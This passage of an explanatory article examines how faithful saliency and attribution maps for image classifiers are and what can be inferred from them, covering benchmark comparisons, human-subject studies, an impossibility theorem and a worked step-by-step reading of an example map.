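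The advantage of pixel values needs more explanation, because the classifier never sees most pixels hidden separately. If the software uses a single partition with hard edges, all the pixels in a segment appear and disappear together, so RISE's formula gives them the same value. Pixel values differ from segment values only if the edges are soft or the partition changes between copies. Suppose two neighbouring segments have values of 4 and −1, and smoothing gives them weights of three-quarters and one-quarter at a pixel near their border. RISE's formula gives that pixel 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 1 = 2.75. With a single partition, pixel values are therefore blends of segment values, much like the enlarged cells of a Grad-CAM map, and may look more precise than they are.

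### Ties inside a segment

A test that removes single pixels needs an order for them, but a segment map gives every pixel in a segment the same value, so the software must break ties arbitrarily. The map (4, 4, −1, −1) puts pixels 1 and 2 before pixels 3 and 4 but doesn't separate the last two. With a black fill, removing pixel 3 before pixel 4 gives an average score of −0.4, the same as the integrated gradients orders in the first table. Removing pixel 4 first gives 0.6, so the same map can get a good or a mediocre deletion score by luck.

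Some of this loss is fair, because pixels 3 and 4 have opposite effects and a reader of the segment map can't tell them apart either. But the tie-breaking rule also affects the shape of the holes. Random tie-breaking scatters them across the segment, while breaking ties by storage order erases the segment row by row. Scattered holes may disrupt the network's classification sooner, which would improve the deletion score and worsen the insertion score. Blended pixel values avoid most ties, and the test then removes the middle of a high-ranking segment before its edges, so some of their advantage could come from more compact holes. Breaking the ties in several random ways and averaging the results would at least reduce the effect of chance.

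Removing whole segments avoids the ties, and Blücher and colleagues did this in their final comparison. They divided each photo into 25 segments and averaged each pixel map's values within each segment. Higher symmetric scores are better.

| Method | Values computed for | Symmetric score |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, fill matching the test | Segments | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, average-colour fill | Segments | 0.40 |
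| LRP | Pixels | 0.35 |
| Hiding one segment at a time | Segments | 0.33 |
| Plain gradient with smoothing | Pixels | 0.30 |
| Plain gradient | Pixels | 0.25 |
| Showing one segment at a time | Segments | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | Pixels | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | Pixels | 0.05 |

Shapley values did best even when computed with a different fill from the one used in the test. Blücher and colleagues conclude that methods based on hiding segments are clearly more faithful than pixel-level ones, but LRP, a pixel-level method that needs only one backward pass, beat two of their four segment-level entries. The test also favours segment maps, just as removing single pixels favours pixel maps. Averaging a pixel map over only 25 segments discards most of its detail.

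The two studies are compatible because Pihlgren and Främling compared pixel and segment values within methods that hide parts of the image, while Blücher and colleagues compared such methods with gradient-based ones. Someone who wants to know which large region matters should give more weight to tests that remove regions. For a thin scratch or a small watermark, the test should remove individual pixels, or at least very small segments.

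### Rankings that do not carry over

Most evidence about attribution methods comes from convolutional networks, and the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues suggests that this evidence mostly doesn't apply to vision transformers. The correlation between rankings averaged 0.35 but was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with faster, simpler attention. The table shows how often a map's highest value fell in a box around the object; a random point scores about 0.61.

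| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM was nearly perfect on Swin-B but worse than chance on EfficientViT-B2, although the grids it enlarges are the same size in both networks. EfficientViT's attention spreads information more evenly over the grid, so the map's peak often lands away from the object. LIME, the only method here that gives one value to each segment, was also the only one to score at least 0.80 on all eight networks.

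Grad-CAM's best results are high in large part because a compact blob in the middle of the photo nearly always passes the test. On the stricter measure, the share of the map inside the object's exact outline, Grad-CAM's score on Swin-B fell from 1.00 to 0.51. No method that Nishankar and colleagues scored this way exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

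These tests check location, but a faithful map may mark the background. The benchmark also included faithfulness correlation, which hides small random groups of pixels and checks whether the classifier's score falls more when the hidden pixels have higher attributions. All the methods had correlations close to zero, and the differences between them were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). Each group covered less than half a percent of the image, so hiding it probably changed the classifier's score too little to measure. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings and leave larger groups to future work.

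The benchmark also takes absolute values and rescales each map from 0 to 1 before every test, so it doesn't evaluate signs. For example, the map (2, 2, 2, −3) becomes (2, 2, 2, 3) and then (0, 0, 0, 1). The falls in score from blackening each pixel are 4, 4, 2 and −3. Their correlation is 0.96 with the original map and −0.96 with the processed map.

Taking absolute values doesn't change RISE's values, which are already positive, but it makes LIME's negative segments positive. In a second faithfulness test, which hides pixels in larger steps, RISE scored higher than LIME on all eight networks. LIME may have scored lower because the benchmark counted its evidence against the class as evidence for it, so the result isn't clear support for pixel values over segment values. The differences between methods in that test also fell just short of significance after correction for the number of tests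 (p = 0.055).

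## What readers can and cannot infer from a saliency map

People often describe a saliency map by saying that the classifier "looks at" or "attends to" the highlighted part of the image. Taken literally this is wrong, because a classifier takes in every pixel and computes its score from all of them. The phrase also combines several claims. If a map of a greyhound photo has a red patch on the dog's head, a reader might conclude that:

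- the patch affected the score for "greyhound"
- the classifier used the object a person sees there, a head
- it used the head as a person would, for example by noticing the long, narrow muzzle
- it would get the photo wrong without the head.

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) points out that attribution methods describe mathematical properties of a model, and that anyone who interprets those properties as "importance" has to justify that interpretation. Readers can infer from most maps only that a highlighted patch affected the model's score, and the exact meaning of "affected" depends on the method.

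| Map | What a strong value supports | Does it show that the prediction would fail without the region? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | A tiny change there would change the score | No |
| Integrated gradients | The difference from the baseline there accounts for part of the change in score | No |
| Occlusion | Covering that patch alone changed the score | Yes, if the top class changed, but only for that patch and fill |
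| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Showing the segment changed the score on average, with various other segments hidden | No |
| RISE | The score tended to be higher when the area was visible | No |
| Grad-CAM | A late layer responded in roughly that area to features that raise the score | No |

Readers cannot infer from a pixel's high value alone that blackening it would change the prediction. In the four-pixel example, suppose the classifier chooses the target class whenever the score is above 0. Integrated gradients from a black baseline gives pixels 1 and 3 the same value, 2. Blackening pixel 1 lowers the score from 3 to −1, which changes the prediction, but blackening pixel 3 lowers it only to 1, which doesn't.

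### Marking an object and using it

None of these maps can show what the classifier recognised in a region. A red patch on the greyhound's head could mean that the classifier responded to the muzzle, the fur, the collar or the contrast between the head and the grass. To tell these apart, someone has to change what is in that region, for example by recolouring the fur or removing the collar.

*Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues) gives three possible reasons why a saliency map doesn't match what a person would mark: the network may use unsuitable parts of the image, the map may misrepresent the network, or people may be wrong about which parts matter.

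People can misjudge which parts of an image are relevant for classifying it. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that the same paper describes, participants ranked 50 segments of a scene by how relevant they were for classifying it. They put the main object first and neglected its surroundings. A second group then saw the segments one at a time, and needed fewer of them to recognise the scene when the order came from a network's attribution map than when it came from the first group's ranking.

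Müller, Thoß and colleagues had people and a ResNet classify the same image fragments, some selected using Grad-CAM or XRAI and others using people's eye movements or drawings. The attribution method that gave usable fragments was largely the same for people and the network. Grad-CAM's fragments worked well for landscapes and indoor scenes but not for single objects, and XRAI's showed the opposite pattern. Human and network performance differed on the fragments chosen by people. A region that is enough for a person to classify an image is therefore not always enough for a network, even when both would give the full image the same label.

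### Captions in the picture

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether people can tell from a saliency map if a classifier used the picture or a caption written into it. They added captions to photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, such as the word "cab" under a cab, and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photos without captions, where a network could stay accurate only if it had learned to use the picture. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption.

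Fifty people then saw integrated gradients and SmoothGrad maps from two of the networks, one trained with only correct captions and one with only random ones. In each task, a participant saw four photos with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and rated their own confidence.

Participants got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two methods led people to the right answer, the other did not, so a person who had seen only one map could not have known whether to trust it.

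The test without captions may not be a fair check on the maps, because it measures whether the network depends on the caption, while a map shows what affected the score. A network could use a correct caption and still classify the image correctly without one. This might excuse some of the maps for the network that always saw correct captions, where people judged the caption more important for cabs. It doesn't explain why people saw no clear difference in importance between the picture and the caption for the other network, which had no reason to use captions because they were random.

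### Judging whether a prediction is right

Many people want a map to help them decide whether to accept a prediction. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 members of the public. Each participant saw photos with a ResNet-34's label and confidence score, and answered whether the label was correct. Some also saw one of four aids:

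- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the class its highest score
- a map from a program that marks the most eye-catching object and ignores the classifier
- the three most similar training photos from the predicted class.

The table shows the average accuracy on everyday photos and on photos of dog breeds.

| Aid | Everyday photos | Dog breeds |
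|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The maps made no significant difference to how well people judged the classifier's labels on everyday photos, and extremal perturbation made people significantly worse at judging its dog breed labels. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the photos in the pool, half of them altered to fool it, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group scored on the dog photos.

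Maps look more helpful when Nguyen and colleagues leave out the altered photos and weight the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. On everyday photos, accepting labels above a fixed confidence level was 81% accurate. People who saw only the confidence score reached 85%, and people who also saw a map reached up to 89%. But the maps of eye-catching objects, which contain no information about the classifier, also helped, so the gain is poor evidence that people learned anything about how the classifier worked.

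Nguyen and colleagues explain that saliency maps often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong. If a network mistakes one bird for another, both the right label and the wrong one depend on the bird. Three photos of the predicted species let people compare the birds directly.

Better localisation scores didn't make the maps more useful. The correlation between a map's overlap with the object and people's accuracy was at most 0.22. Expertise may not help much either. Five machine-learning researchers with Grad-CAM averaged 68%, compared with 77% for six who had similar photos, but these groups are very small.

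*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations in studies with nearly 1,000 participants. When participants saw one prediction and its explanation at a time, they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing.

In a harder task, participants saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation, and had to choose the correct one. The researchers hid the class names so participants couldn't answer from their own knowledge. Participants got about 40% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations evidently contain some information about which prediction is right, but not enough to rely on. Even so, participants preferred a model with explanations unless a model without them was about 6% to 11% more accurate.

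### Finding a shortcut nobody expected

A map is most useful to a developer when it reveals a shortcut, such as a watermark that happens to appear with one class. LIME revealed one such shortcut, the identification codes on scanned documents, but researchers already knew about those codes. Shortcuts are harder to find when the developer doesn't know what to look for.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in training images so that they knew which models relied on them. They then tested attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation, assuming that the user did not know about the artefact. The explanations were ineffective at detecting this reliance, especially when the artefact was something like a blurred background. A map can mark the background but cannot show that the model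 is responding to the blur, so a reader could easily think it is responding to the scenery.

Attribution maps also made models appear to rely on artefacts when they didn't. A suspicious patch on a map is therefore only a reason to run a test. If a watermark seems to matter, the developer can paint over it, or add it to photos of other classes, and see whether the predictions change.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes, more hopefully, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare very different kinds of explanation on this task. But such evaluations compare models that have learned a shortcut with models that haven't, and a developer usually has just one model and no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

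### When maps helped people

Müller's review covers 68 studies of how saliency maps affect human performance, up to February 2024. Of these, 47 compared people's performance with and without maps. Maps improved performance in 55% of the 47, made no difference in 70% and made it worse in 30%, which adds up to more than 100% because one study can have several results. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis and the review didn't exclude weak studies.

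Whether saliency maps helped people depended more on the task than on the type of map. Müller describes three experiments in which Colin and colleagues asked people to predict a classifier's answers. Maps helped when the classifier had a bias and when it had learned to distinguish two similar kinds of leaf, but not when people had to understand why it kept confusing two similar classes. Müller attributes this to maps showing where the evidence is but not how the classifier interprets it. The location is enough to reveal that a classifier is using the background instead of the animal. But if a classifier confuses two species of fox, the map marks the fox whichever species it predicts, so the map doesn't show why it confuses them.

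| Task | Did maps usually help? |
|---|---|
| Finding a bias in the classifier | Yes, with some false conclusions |
| Learning to tell similar categories apart | Yes, when people trained with the maps |
| Understanding why it confuses similar classes | No |
| Classifying everyday or specialist images | No, apart from comparisons with guessing |

Medical studies mostly fit this pattern. Maps usually did not make doctors more accurate. In a study by Sayres and colleagues, maps helped doctors when disease was present but also led them to diagnose disease in normal images. This is a serious problem in screening, where most patients are healthy. In a study by Jungmann and colleagues, maps alone did not improve diagnoses, but showing them with the model's prediction and confidence score did. The improvement could have come from the prediction.

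Chu and colleagues asked people to guess ages from photos of faces. Surprisingly, distorted maps did no more harm than normal ones. Müller thinks map quality would matter more in tasks that depend on location, such as searching an image for a defect. That seems likely, because a person guessing someone's age already knows where the face is.

Several studies added to the map information about *what* the classifier had found, such as training images similar to the highlighted area. In all of them, this worked better than a map alone. Müller warns that researchers often design such studies to show off a new method, so the advantage may be smaller in a neutral comparison.

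### Confirmation bias

*AttributionLab* (2023) describes how confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it fits what one already believes, affects how people read saliency maps. If a map highlights the object that people expect, they conclude that the network uses the object and that the attribution method works. Both conclusions are wrong if the network uses something else. If the map highlights something unexpected, people can't tell whether the network or the method is at fault.

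The bias also affects professionals. According to Müller's review, developers who used maps to look for faults sometimes stopped after finding one apparent problem in a few examples. They also tended to assume that highlighted features were relevant if the prediction was right and irrelevant if it was wrong. The classifier may use the same feature in both cases, so readers can't tell whether a feature is relevant from whether the prediction is right.

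The format of a map can strengthen the bias. Segmentation software draws the outlines in a segment-level map, but when a bird's whole head is coloured, it can look as if the classifier recognised a head. People in the studies of DSEG-LIME and ShapBPT liked maps with clean shapes, but such maps may be more persuasive than they should be. Müller cites research in which well-placed, easily understood maps made people agree with the classifier whether it was right or wrong.

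Pixel-level maps can look more precise than they are. A line of bright dots along a cat's whisker may come from an edge in the photo or from noise in the gradient, even if the classifier didn't use the whisker. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) asked people to pick out the map for an animal's true class from four maps of the same photo. People chose correctly 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM, 31.7% with plain gradients and 22.2% with integrated gradients, when guessing would give 25%. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the fine detail may have been counterproductive. Each survey had only 20 to 25 respondents, and the score measures how well people could match a map to a class, not how faithful the map was to the classifier.

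A reader can reduce the influence of a saliency map's format by displaying the same evidence in another format. Averaging a pixel map over square blocks removes the fine lines, and making a segment map with a different partition changes the shapes. A conclusion that depends on a fine line, such as a whisker, or on a shape, such as the outline of a head, may not hold after these changes.

### An impossibility result

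Some inferences from a saliency map fail even for a perfectly careful reader who avoids confirmation bias. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness is the adding-up property described earlier. The paper defines linearity to mean that when the score is a sum of separate functions, one per pixel, each pixel gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

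The theorem concerns what happens when a pixel changes by a limited amount, $\delta$, from its value in the image. It makes two assumptions:

- The baseline lies at least partly outside that range. A black baseline does, unless the pixel is nearly black.
- The model could be any member of a flexible family, which can behave in any chosen way inside the range and follow simple straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks with ReLUs are flexible enough.

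A classifier with a single input pixel shows the problem. Suppose the pixel's value is 0.8, the baseline is black (0), and we want to know how the score changes between 0.7 and 0.9. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at 0.8 minus the score at 0. All four models below score 1 at 0.8.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score from 0.7 to 0.9 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Rises from 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 |
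| B | 0 | Falls from 1.5 to 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | Stays at 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | Rises from 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 |

When a pixel has an attribution of 1, the score may rise, fall or stay the same as the pixel gets brighter. In model D the pixel has an attribution of 0, although the score is as sensitive to it as in model A. The attribution depends on the score at the baseline, and a flexible model can have any score there without changing its behaviour near the image. The same holds for images with many pixels, because linearity requires a pixel that affects the score separately from the others to get the same attribution as it would alone.

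Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a reader who uses the attribution to choose between two hypotheses, such as "brightening this pixel raises the score" and "brightening it lowers the score". Specificity is the reader's chance of accepting the first when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of accepting the second when it is true, both for the least favourable model. For any rule the reader might follow,

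$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves equality, with ½ for each. So a reader who has only the attribution isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing at whether a change would move the score, or in which direction.

The guarantee covers the worst case, and networks trained on real data might be easier to read than models A to D. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ten networks on each of three sets of small images. They changed individual pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing, and so were three methods that the theorem doesn't cover (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME). Those three sometimes did much better on data in tables, such as credit records.

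The image experiments are a hard test because a single pixel barely affects the score. Few readers would ask about one pixel, and the results don't show that maps are useless for finding an important region. But the theorem also applies to groups of pixels, so combining pixels into segments does not restore the guarantee.

Some inferences remain valid despite this result. If the model is linear, the attributions show how the score changes. The plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes because it measures their effect on the score. A complete method still correctly divides up the score's difference from the baseline, but that division cannot be relied on to predict the effect of a small change.

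The most general way out is to run the classifier on changed images. Suppose the score changes at most $L$ times as fast as the pixel, and a change in score of at least $\varepsilon$ counts as an effect. With $n$ runs at random values of the pixel, Bilodeau and colleagues' test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

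For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs detect an effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of pixels. For a ten-pixel watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting an effect more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs, because the test has to search all the ways in which the ten pixels could change together. A narrower test, of whether the score changes when one particular fill covers the watermark, takes only one extra run.

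### Different networks, different maps

A reader may also want to draw conclusions beyond one network, for example about which features make a photo look fake to people. This works only if networks that make similar predictions also have similar maps.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) explains that when features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are, equally good models can rely on different ones. Any attribution method must therefore rank two such features differently from model to model, misrepresent what some of the models rely on, or leave the two features unranked.

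Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, tested this on real networks. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked. They took six networks already trained on other images and trained a small extra part on top of each to predict the ratings. They repeated this ten times per network with different random seeds and data splits.

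People's ratings of authenticity correlated strongly (0.84) with their ratings of image quality, so the researchers also measured how well each network predicted authenticity after they removed the effect of quality. The last column shows how well the Grad-CAM maps of a network's ten versions agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Network | Correlation with authenticity | With quality removed | Agreement between versions |
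|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The maps were usually stable within a network, partly because its ten versions differed only in the small added part. Maps from different networks agreed much less, with low to moderate correlations for Grad-CAM and mostly low ones for LIME. For maps made by covering patches of several sizes, correlations between networks were near zero, except between the two VGG networks (0.35).

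A saliency map can look reliable and still mislead, as the VGG networks show. Their Grad-CAM maps were among the most stable, and LIME's surrogate fitted them better than it fitted the other networks. Yet they had learned almost nothing about authenticity apart from quality, so someone who used their maps to find out what makes an image look authentic would mostly have found what makes it look high in quality.

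Disagreement between the networks doesn't prove that any of the maps are unfaithful. The networks may rely on different parts of the image, and they can make different mistakes even if their overall accuracy is similar. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that such maps are at best weak evidence about how people make these judgements.

### Reading one map, step by step

The map (4, 4, −1, −1) can illustrate a careful reading. Kernel SHAP produced it for the four-pixel image, using the segments {1, 2} and {3, 4} and a black fill. On a symmetric blue-white-red scale, the left half is full red and the right half is pale blue. The classifier again chooses the class when the score is above 0.

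1. **Find out which question the map answers.** This one explains the logit of the target class, so it doesn't show why that class beat a particular rival. Elisha and colleagues warn that people misread maps when nobody states the question.
2. **Translate the colours into numbers.** Full red is 4 and pale blue is −1. Compared with black, the left segment raised the score by 4 and the right one lowered it by 1.
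3. **Count the independent values.** The map colours four pixels but contains only two values. It can't show any difference between pixels 3 and 4.
4. **Check that the map depends on the classifier.** Replacing the weights 4, 2 and −3 with random numbers would change both segment values, so this map passes. For a real network, remake the map after scrambling the weights. If the method samples at random, also repeat it with another seed.
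5. **Change the segments.** With one pixel per segment, the map becomes (2, 2, 2, −3). Pixel 3 turns from blue to red, so the blue half is not evidence that both of its pixels oppose the class.
6. **Change the fill.** With mid-grey, the two segments get 3 and −0.5. Both signs stay the same, but the exact sizes hold only for black.
7. **Test the claim that matters.** If the claim is that the classifier needs the left half, hide it. The score falls to −1 with black and to 0 with grey, so the classifier no longer chooses the class with either fill. On a photo, hide an equally large region elsewhere as well, in case any patch of that size would have the same effect.
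8. **Try other images.** In the image (1, 0, 1, 1), blackening pixel 1 changes nothing, because pixel 2 is already black. A finding about one image may not hold for the next.
9. **Write down only what passed.** In this image, the classifier needs the left pair to choose the class, at least with black and grey fills. The right pair contains one pixel that supports the class and one that opposes it. To claim that the classifier recognised a particular object in either half, someone would have to change what is there and run the classifier again.
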